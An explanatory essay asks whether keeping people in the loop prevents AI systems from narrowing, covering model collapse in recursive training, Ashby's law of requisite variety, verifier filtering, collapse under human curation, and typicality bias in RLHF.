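# Does keeping people in the loop stop AI systems from collapsing into narrow or brittle behaviour?

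## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many AI systems learn from their own results. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may train on text that earlier models wrote. A game-playing program may improve by playing millions of games against itself, and a heating controller may retune itself every night using the temperatures it produced that day. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person supplies or checks something along the way, and call the loop closed when nobody does. Closed loops are cheap and fast, but they sometimes go wrong in a recognisable way. The system starts to repeat itself, or settles into habits that work only under conditions it created.

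A common explanation for why AI systems collapse into narrow or brittle behaviour is that no people are in the loop. The strongest form of this claim is that any system that keeps optimising on its own results will eventually narrow, and that people are necessary to prevent this because they bring variety, judgement and surprise that no machine can supply. The weaker claim that people often help is easy to accept, but it leaves open whether a system could avoid narrowing without them.

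Testing this claim requires fixed meanings for some words. An optimiser is any process that repeatedly changes behaviour to raise a score, whether by training, search or selection. A loop is an arrangement in which a system's outputs affect its own later inputs, training data or settings. A policy is the rule by which an agent (a system that acts, such as a robot or a game program) chooses an action in each situation. For example, "if the road is wet, brake early" could be part of a driving policy. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself or by setting tasks for them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes under self-play a "zero-data" version that starts from a language model and no training examples. Robustness means keeping performance up in conditions, or with partners or opponents, that the system did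 not meet in training.

### Who makes the claim

One version of the claim comes from Humans in the Loop (2025), a company that sells data annotation, in which people label and correct the examples that models learn from. It presents human annotation as the way to prevent collapse. The model flags cases where its confidence is low, for instance below 80%, annotators correct them, and the corrected cases go back into training, which the company describes as "immunizing" the model. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and its article ends with an invitation to book a call, but the mechanism could still work. This version is also more modest than one that relies on human unpredictability, since it only requires annotators to contribute corrections. However, the company does not compare a loop with annotators to the same loop with some other check.

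Forum and blog writers go much further, arguing that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would gain from having people around. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that learning is compression, in which a mind finds patterns in messy data and stores them. Simulation only unpacks patterns the mind already holds, so the post calls self-play "sterile" because it teaches nothing new about the world. New patterns have to come from complexity that nobody simulated, and the post argues that human civilisation is the largest known source of it. *AI Needs Us?*, another LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion from chaos theory. It argues that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until prediction fails, so a machine would have to keep some people and watch them to learn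 what people will do. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), a blog post, puts the idea most neatly, saying that people may be valuable "not despite their unpredictability, but because of it".

A. Nobody's *Living with AGI* makes a different argument that is easy to confuse with these. It suggests that people might survive as emergency caretakers for an artificial general intelligence, because a solar flare that wrecks electronics would leave human brains working and able to improvise repairs. This argument relies on people and machines breaking for different reasons. The paper favours keeping the caretakers few, closely managed and predictable, and concedes that the machine "doesn't truly need humans".

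### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse means a lasting loss of variety or competence that the loop itself produces. This excludes failures caused by changes in the world. Humans in the Loop correctly warns, for example, that a model trained on the cars of 2023 may struggle with those of 2025, but the loop doesn't cause that failure because the cars themselves have changed.

The most familiar kind of collapse is loss of variety. A recipe program might retrain each month on the recipes it suggested the month before. Tomato pasta, its most common suggestion, becomes a little more common each time. Stews become rare, and after a month without any, the program has no stews to learn from, though every recipe it suggests may still be excellent. Model collapse, in which models trained over generations on model output lose rare cases and then accuracy, begins this way.

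A loop can also produce an exploitable strategy, one that some opponent can beat reliably, even an opponent who is weak against everyone else. Two copies of a tennis program practise only with each other, and neither ever hits a drop shot, so neither learns to run forward. Their rallies get better and better. A mediocre player with a drop shot then beats both of them all afternoon. (Go programs turn out to have a hole of roughly this sort.)

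The heating controller illustrates loss of control when conditions change. Suppose it holds a room at 20 degrees so well that the temperature barely moves. The data it collects each night then contain almost nothing about how the room responds to a strong burst of heat, and random noise in those data makes its settings drift. At the first hard frost it overshoots, then corrects too far, and the room's temperature swings up and down.

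These failures can occur separately. Someone who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order uses all three moves equally often but loses every round to anyone who has noticed the pattern. A noughts-and-crosses player who has a single correct reply to each position shows almost no variety and never loses. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, published by Principia Cybernetica, describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment, finding food and avoiding poison, with only two actions, moving more randomly or less. So evidence that people keep a system varied does not show that they keep it hard to beat or reliable when conditions change. Any claim that a system is varied must also specify how variety is measured. The rock-paper-scissors player has maximum variety if one counts the moves used, and none if one counts the orders in which they are played.

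### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the claim needs all of these:

1. Closed loops narrow.
2. People add something that the loop lacks.
3. What they add prevents the narrowing.
4. Nothing cheaper does the same.

It is plausible that closed loops narrow, because an optimiser repeats whatever scored well and then learns from a record full of those repetitions. It is much less obvious that they must. The word "sterile" in *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* obscures the difference between receiving no new information from outside and having nothing left to learn. The rules of chess already determine which positions are won, but a program that knows only the rules plays terribly until it has worked out some of those facts. Most of what a system needs to learn can therefore follow from what it already has. Self-play cannot teach a chess program about the weather,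 but a program with that narrow subject matter can still be superb at chess.

The "variety, judgement and surprise" that people are said to add are different things, and the forum arguments rely heavily on surprise. *AI Needs Us?* appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and suggests that no program shorter than a human life could capture it. But a long record of coin tosses has the same property, and nobody learns anything from it except how those coins fell. A commenter under the post similarly objects that the only way to get more digits of pi is to compute them, so a machine bent on maximal learning should turn everything into computers for pi. The commenter concludes that the argument "proves too much". The author answers that a superintelligence would prefer more complex objects of study, which helps with the pi objection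 but doesn't address the coin tosses.

The useful concept is outside information, meaning information about the world or the task that the loop did not generate itself. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* uses a similar idea when it treats human surprises as evidence of where a model's assumptions fail. But a person who behaves unexpectedly mostly exposes errors in a model of people, which may not help correct a model of heating systems or of Go. Similarly, a coach may show a tennis program a dozen new serves but never a drop shot. In such cases, the third premise can fail while the second holds.

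The sharpest dispute is over what could substitute for people. Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. They rank the candidates from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, but the ranking does not cover choosing what to evaluate in the first place. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, flatly rejects the fourth premise. It argues that even if diverse advice helps a superintelligence, the superintelligence could design AI minds that are more diverse than people and take fewer resources to run. A commenter on the complexity post suggests a carefully designed chaotic mechanism as a substitute. The post's author replies that tampering with the source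 contaminates the data, much as model-written text does when it gets into training sets. That is a decent reason to leave people alone if one wants to study them, but it does not justify preferring them to a telescope or any other source of data that the loop did not produce. The 2026 blog post concedes that its case weakens if simulating people comes to take few resources.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

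The argument is older than machine learning. W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Requisite Variety*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a game to explain what every successful regulator must have. Player D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R aims for a cell marked *a*.

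| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without β and γ, D decides which outcome R gets.

Ashby's general result covers tables in which no outcome occurs twice in a column, so that a regulator stuck on one response lets every disturbance through. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r/c*. Six disturbances against three responses leave at least two outcomes. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

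V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response)

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. "Only variety can destroy variety", as Ashby put it. A press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get twenty equally good negatives.

It is tempting to read the case for people straight off this. The world produces more disturbances than a narrowed policy has responses for, people have plenty of responses, so add people. But the law sets a floor under failure and guarantees no success, and the kind of variety matters. Ashby's second proof brings this out. It uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. Write E for the outcome and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains once one knows the disturbance. The uncertainty of a pair is the same whichever member one counts first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).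 The rule about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Substituting, H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), and the right-hand side cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and all of the regulator's variety can go into steadying the outcome. If R responds at random, paying no attention to D, then H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the outcome stays at least as uncertain as the disturbance was. Unrelated variety buys nothing. By this formula a person whose surprises have no connection with the trouble at hand is worth as much as a pair of dice. (Dice can help in another way, by making a system try things it would otherwise never try, but that is a different mechanism and the law does not cover it.)

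Principia Cybernetica's account overlooks this point. Heylighen and Joslyn reason that because possible disturbances are unlimited, one should always try to maximise internal variety. Spare responses are worth having when nobody knows what is coming, but only if something picks the right one in time, and the law doesn't cover how that choice is made. Heylighen and Joslyn also point out that a regulator doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, because buffering, such as a thick wall that keeps out the cold, removes variety without any response.

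The regulator, R, can be a machine or an animal as well as a person. Ashby's examples include thermostats and a mouse running from a cat. His law also limits human regulators, because no regulator can do more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. Ashby concluded that Hitler's personal control over Germany was limited by one man's capacity, and the same limit applies to one supervisor watching a fast machine.

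Two other passages in the book support the claim more. Ashby asks why higher animals have sensitive skins and an urge to play, which bring in more variety than they immediately need. He answers that some of this variety threatens the animal and some is information it can use against the threat, so it should take in as much of the useful part as it can. In the following chapter he considers regulators that detect a disturbance only through its effects, like a thermostat that registers a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool. The better such a regulator works, the less information reaches it. This is a reason to keep a loop open, but a second thermometer could do that without a person.

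Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept "a limited tautology" that may suit particular control problems. Ashby had already accepted part of this criticism when he wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns what one can arrange in a rectangular table. The law therefore cannot count as evidence that real loops collapse or that people prevent the collapse. But it does imply that a test should check whether the human contribution varies with the disturbances.

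### Five human roles and four questions

"People in the loop" covers several roles. A person can be a source of data, writing the text or playing the games from which a system learns. A selector chooses among outputs the system has already produced, so even good choices can only remove outputs. A corrector steps in when an action goes wrong and demonstrates a better one. A partner or opponent acts in the same task at the same time, and the system has to adapt. A supervisor can approve or overrule the system's actions, but may go weeks without doing either. Annotators are mostly sources and correctors. The people in the superintelligence arguments are sources of data just by going about their lives. Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates the improvement, which may be a person reviewing each change, people auditing an automatic signal, or nobody. That scheme describes selectors and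 supervisors well but leaves out partners and opponents.

Four questions apply to every case, whatever the role:

1. Does the loop collapse without people?
2. Does it hold with them?
3. Would something other than people do as well?
4. Do people ever cause the collapse?

The first two questions have to be answered together, because a loop that holds with people in it proves little if it would also have held without them. A useful test therefore changes the people's involvement and keeps everything else the same. But if people contribute ten thousand examples, any improvement might come from having more data, or from having data the loop did not write, rather than from the people themselves. Only a comparison with the same amount of data from another source, such as a sensor, a proof checker or a differently built program, can separate these explanations, which is why the third question is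 so important.

The last question matches none of the premises, because people who make the claim rarely consider that the narrowing could start with the humans, though it easily could. People choosing among a system's answers may keep picking the same agreeable one until the system produces little else. A supervisor who has approved correct suggestions for a month may stop reading new ones.

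## Models trained on their own output, with and without fresh human data

The best-known version of the claim concerns model collapse. Here people contribute only data, and the worry is that without a steady supply of their work, each generation of models will be a worse copy of the last. Researchers call model-generated material "synthetic data" and the original material "real data", even if no person made the original.

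### Why refitting loses rare cases

If stews make up 1% of the recipe program's suggestions and it retrains on 100 recipes drawn from its own output, the chance that none of them is a stew is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If none is, the new version gives stews a probability of zero. If three stews turn up by luck, their share rises to 3% and the next draw starts from there. The share moves up and down at random, with no tendency in either direction, but once it reaches zero, the program never suggests a stew again.

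Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that in a loop like this, every item but one eventually disappears. Each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so there is a 1% chance that the program ends up suggesting only stew. Larger samples delay the loss but don't prevent it. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so they lose rare cases less abruptly, but they introduce other errors. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or training may miss the best fit.

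A bell curve, or Gaussian, shows the same loss in a form that is easy to calculate. It has a mean and a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which serves here as the measure of variety. Draw M samples, compute their mean and variance, and generate the next M samples from a bell curve with those values. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so their spread comes out too small. On average the shortfall is the squared distance between the two means, which is v/M when the current variance is v. The refitted variance v′ is therefore, on average,

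E[v′] = (1 − 1/M) v

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the same factor for a single refit. The factors multiply over generations, so with M = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. Shumailov and colleagues assume the corrected estimates in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors multiply, so that a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves only 99%. With M = 100, the median corrected run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations, although a few runs with very large variance keep the average at its original level. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that the variance goes to zero for any fixed sample size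 of three or more. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that, without real data, variance survives if and only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations.

Now replace 10 of every 100 samples with fresh draws from the original source, whose variance is σ². If the mean stays put, the mixture has variance 0.9v + 0.1σ², and refitting shrinks that by the usual 1%:

E[v′] = 0.99 (0.9v + 0.1σ²)

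The variance stops changing when v′ equals v, which gives v = (0.099/0.109) σ², or about 91% of the original. Each generation closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so the variance is close to that level within a few dozen generations.

| Fresh real samples per 100 | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 91% | 56% | 50% |
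| 10 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

(Letting the mean drift raises the ten-sample figure to about 95%, because real samples then fall off-centre and widen the spread.) The benefit here depends mostly on the number of fresh samples rather than their share. With R fresh samples per generation, the variance settles near R/(R + 1) of the original, so ten real samples help about as much among 1,000 as among 100. The fresh samples also don't have to come from people; if the bell curve describes room temperatures, they come from a thermometer.

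### Replacing data and accumulating it

In one of the first experiments, circulated in 2023, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from those articles, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real test articles. When they kept no original data in the training set, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

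When the experimenters mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. This looks like the bell-curve result, but these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason performance held up. The collapse was probably also faster because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual text even before any sampling error occurs.

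Alemohammad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). A model trained on its own output keeps getting worse unless it also receives enough fresh real data, according to the summary of their work in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Most of this early work assumed that each generation's data replace the previous generation's, whereas on the web new pages are added to the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating them, so that each new model trains on the original set plus everything generated since. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on real test stories rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level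 or fell when they accumulated them. Because the accumulating models had more data to learn from, they also tried replacing the old data with a wholly synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so quantity alone does not explain the benefit.

Their theory, for a chain of simple linear models, explains the difference. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so its squared random error is multiplied by 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. For the large synthetic set, the terms are 1/*i*, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

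A model's error can stay bounded while its output loses variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the resulting generators could draw only one face. When generated images were added to the earlier data, major differences such as gender survived, but the error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared. They define avoiding collapse as keeping error bounded, and accumulating data largely meets that definition, although it only partly preserves variety.

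Turgeman and Tirer work out the trade-off exactly for bell curves. If data accumulate but no real data arrive after the first batch, the expected squared error of the mean stays between its starting value and twice that value. Reducing the error towards zero requires new real data. Any fixed share of real data is enough, even if nobody can tell which samples are real. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(*t* + 2) at generation *t* works, but 1/√*t* does not.

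This is less reassuring in practice than in theory, because the estimate of the mean improves drastically more slowly once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. Below half, it improves at the same rate as with purely real data. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures, on a standard set of small photographs. The model improved on its starting quality with every share of real data they tried, though with small shares the improvement stopped after a while. Without real data, it never improved on its starting quality.

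### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict all this in *Strong Model Collapse*. They find that even 1% synthetic data in the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows, and that mixing in real data does not fix the problem.

The main model is linear regression. Suppose the true relationship has slope w, and the synthetic data come from a source with a slightly wrong slope, w + δ. If a share p of the data is synthetic, then with unlimited data the fitted slope is w + pδ. More data can't remove the error pδ, because the new data contain the same mistake in the same proportion. The squared error therefore has a floor proportional to p²δ², which disappears only if the synthetic share goes to zero.

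Because the share of synthetic data is squared, a 1% share gives an error floor of only one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. That could still matter to a developer who spends heavily on tiny gains in accuracy, but it is much less serious than a language model degrading into lists of jackrabbits.

The results are compatible because the assumptions differ. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed source of synthetic data, so the error in that source never shrinks. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the synthetic data come from the latest model. As real samples improve that model, its errors shrink, and so does their effect on the next model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove only that error stays bounded, which can be true even if it never falls below some level. The web probably resembles both setups, since pages written by old models stay up with their errors while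 newer models add better pages. In the terms used here, strong model collapse is mostly contamination, because the model stops improving but doesn't get narrower from one generation to the next.

Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models often suffer more from poor synthetic data, although the effect can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its data. Other recent work is also less reassuring than the bell-curve example. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that loops need more human data than earlier studies implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives its models fresh real data every round and still finds that a single approximation, truncation, makes them drift steadily away from the original. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data avoids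 collapse only if the models satisfy certain mathematical regularity conditions.

### Variety among models

If people help because they differ from the model, other models might help for the same reason. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic data from a few sources are more fragile than those trained on synthetic data from many, though it gives anchoring in human data as the standard remedy.

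Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, directly tested the effect of variety among models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own share. In every round the models generated text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them again. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the groups' average perplexity on real articles.

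A single model trained on all the data did best for only the first two or three rounds, then deteriorated fast. Sixteen models began badly, because each had seen so little text, but improved as the rounds went on. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both model families tested. The optimal number of models depended on the length of the run and the size of the models. It kept rising when Hodel and West extended the run to 20 rounds, and at ten rounds it was sixteen instead of four when the models were nearly three times as large. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text lowered perplexity, most of all for the single model, but barely changed the optimal number.

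Follow-up experiments suggest that splitting the data does more than reduce the amount of degraded synthetic text each model trains on. Two models trained on different slices outperformed two trained on the same slice, and a pair from different families outperformed a pair from the same family. Adding a second identical model did not prevent the decline. Hodel and West's explanation is that even when a model can learn nothing more from its own text, a model with different knowledge still can.

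They measure variety among models by counting the models, however, and this count stays at four even if the four become nearly identical. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, measure how far apart the models' outputs are. They treat the models as a network in which each one trains on its own real data plus λ times as much synthetic data from its neighbours. When influence runs equally in both directions and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, they prove that

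variance between models ≤ variance between their real data sources / (1 + λμ)²

where μ measures how well connected the network is. If every model draws equally on all of them, itself included, μ is 1. With half of the training data synthetic (λ = 1), at most a quarter of the original variance between models remains. With 90% synthetic (λ = 9), at most 1% does.

Their experiments with four image generators support the same conclusion. One generator had photographs of all ten kinds of object in the dataset, and the others had only two or three kinds each. More synthetic data and denser connections between the generators generally made their outputs more alike. Generators retrained in isolation stayed different, but largely because they were becoming unstable.

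So the exchange that helps Hodel and West's models also reduces the differences that make it helpful. Their data are consistent with this, since the range of perplexities the models assigned to real text narrowed in every group between the first round and the last. Variety among models can replace fresh human data for a while, perhaps a long while if the network is sparse, but each model needs its own source of real data to maintain that variety indefinitely.

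### Checking synthetic data from outside

Another remedy is to filter the generator's output without changing the generator. Yi and colleagues study a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier (a person or another program) gives each item only a yes or no, and the next model trains on the accepted items.

Without a verifier, the next model is expected to resemble the current one, plus some random error, and nothing corrects it when it drifts. A verifier that rejects answers far from its estimate of the truth pulls the model towards that estimate, because the remaining data are, on average, slightly closer to it than the model was. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that, as samples grow, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's knowledge. The model therefore improves until it is right if the verifier is right, but if the verifier is slightly biased, the model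 usually improves at first, then stalls or gets worse as it absorbs the bias. Stricter filtering makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

One experiment tested this on handwritten digits. An image generator was first trained on 500 real examples, and a separate program, the verifier, was trained on 60,000 to rate how real the generator's digits looked. In each of 40 rounds, the experimenters retrained the generator on the best-rated tenth of its images of each digit. Its final score was 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without the filter, image quality deteriorated sharply. Verifiers trained on fewer real images helped less, and with weak ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

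No person judged any of the digits, so something other than people clearly kept the loop from collapsing. But the verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and its yes-or-no answers passed on some of that information. It also rejected a disproportionate share of the digits that were hard to draw, so a loop with a verifier can become more accurate while losing rare cases.

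Which training examples to keep depends on how good the generator is. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyse a checker that selects examples by difficulty and, in one version, by correctness. When both the generator and the checker are excellent, keeping the hard examples gives the lowest error. When the generator is poor, as it is in a collapsing loop, keeping the easy ones is better. They also show that selection can keep a loop stable where training on everything would not. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified portion of synthetic data beat training on the full human-written set. Chen and colleagues find across their survey that self-improvement is strongest where the outside check is strongest, and that collapse appears where the check is weak.

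### People or outside information

In all these cases, the training loop avoids collapse when information about the target keeps coming in from outside it. The mathematics is the same whether or not a person supplies that information, and the experimental results differ surprisingly little. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, wrote the "real" children's stories that kept Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models from collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues also used stories by another company's model as the original data in one of their tests. Machine-written text can prevent collapse as long as the loop did not produce it and it represents what the new model is supposed to learn.

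The case for people is stronger when the target is human writing. GPT-4 could write passable children's stories because it had learned from a vast amount of human text. If a model is meant to keep up with human language, people eventually have to supply the information, because physical measurements can't show how people talk this year. This need depends on the target, so it doesn't apply to every model. A model of protein shapes, for example, needs laboratory measurements instead.

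The human data mixed into these experiments was stored text, so no person was in the loop. Nobody wrote anything new or looked at outputs to supply the 10% of Wikipedia that Shumailov and colleagues mixed back in, or the original stories in the accumulating loop. Human text also entered the supposedly closed loops, because both Shumailov and colleagues and Hodel and West used passages from the original articles as prompts in every round. Live contributors help when the archive is too small, because accumulation alone cannot get below the error of the first real sample. They also help when the archive is out of date, but that is a different problem from collapse.

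People can also contribute to collapse by posting chatbot answers under their own names, because developers then count synthetic text as human. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, with 90 to 95% of each batch synthetic and a million samples collected, being able to identify the real samples increased the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

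## People choosing among a model's outputs

People who post a chatbot's answers online ask a few times and post only the answer they like best, and the next model may train on what they post. This selection adds human judgement to the training data with almost no extra effort, but it can also narrow the range of a model's outputs, and in theory it does so even with unlimited data.

### Retraining on the outputs people pick

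The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request and lets them enlarge the one they prefer. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when each new model trains on such data.

In their analysis, every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. The current model generates K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). If two candidates differ in reward by 0.1, the person picks the better one 52.5% of the time, which is a very slight preference. The next model then learns to produce each output exactly as often as people picked it. When K is large, the new probability p′ is

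p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over the current model's outputs. The denominator is the same for every output, so only differences in reward matter. Take two equally common styles whose rewards differ by 0.1. Each round multiplies the ratio between them by exp(0.1), and after 50 rounds it is exp(5), or about 148. The two styles now stand at about 99 to 1. Choosing among fewer candidates slows this down, but not by much: with four, as on Midjourney, 50 rounds lead to about 98 to 2.

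The theorem covers any number of styles. If r* is the highest reward available, then in each round

E′[exp(r)] ≥ E[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

The average reward keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, so it climbs to the maximum and the variance of reward falls to zero. Some variety can survive, because outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If people liked several styles exactly equally, and more than any others, all of those styles would remain. But exact ties are presumably rare, and a difference too small for anyone to notice in a single choice is enough to eliminate a style.

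The recipe program lost its stews by chance, so larger samples would have delayed the loss. But they don't help here, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, using an image-recognition program to choose among its pictures. When the program favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the generator came to produce only aeroplanes. In another run, the program favoured any picture it could classify confidently. This rule didn't target any particular kind of object, but the mix still became more and more uneven because the program was more confident about some kinds than others. So any chooser with consistent preferences, human or not, will cause the collapse.

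Mixing in real data that nobody has selected stops the collapse. Suppose the two styles are equally common in the real data, and these make up a fixed share of every training set. With many candidates per choice, the formula gives these long-run results:

| Real data in each training set | Long-run share of the less popular style |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 48% |

Selection has an equally strong effect however large the dataset is, so the share of fresh samples matters here, whereas their number mattered more when chance caused the loss. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each output is selected from K candidates, the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, or less than a quarter with four candidates. In their image test, two thirds of the data were real, and the ten kinds of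 object stayed about equally common. The proof also works if the unselected data are samples saved from the first model, so an archive of old outputs can limit the drift without any new human contribution.

### Why raters favour familiar answers

Chatbot developers apply the same kind of selection on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. A penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. With many candidates per choice, t rounds of retraining on picked outputs give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, so the 50 rounds above correspond to a β of 0.02.

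This training often leads to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many would be acceptable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to what they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Suppose the reward for answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

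r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

where p(y) is the answer's probability under the base model. The best policy under RLHF gives y a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward turns this into

p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one and rescales them to sum to one. If three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the power is 3, the cubed probabilities are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their total gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The third joke goes from appearing one time in ten to about one time in 244.

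To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and calculated each answer's probability under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

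This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish how strong the sharpening is. The estimates of α apply to an answer's average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go straight into it. The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, and raters who prefer it for that reason aren't biased. And the bias may not be specifically human, since GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four extra datasets.

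### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the request instead of the model. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but for a request for a distribution, that response is a set of different jokes.

In creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities raised diversity, measured by how far apart the answers were in meaning, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges' average rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. The probabilities may contribute little, however, because a plain request for five jokes already scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the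 technique does about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 responses from GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for probabilities and 93% when it didn't.

The researchers also tested the technique on a model at different stages of training. With ordinary requests, the diversity of its poems fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after training on example answers and 11% after training on preferences. When the researchers asked for a distribution, diversity stayed at around 30%, so much of the variety was still in the model. This makes mode collapse less serious than the loss of rare cases in model collapse, where a recipe program that has lost stews can't produce one however the request is worded.

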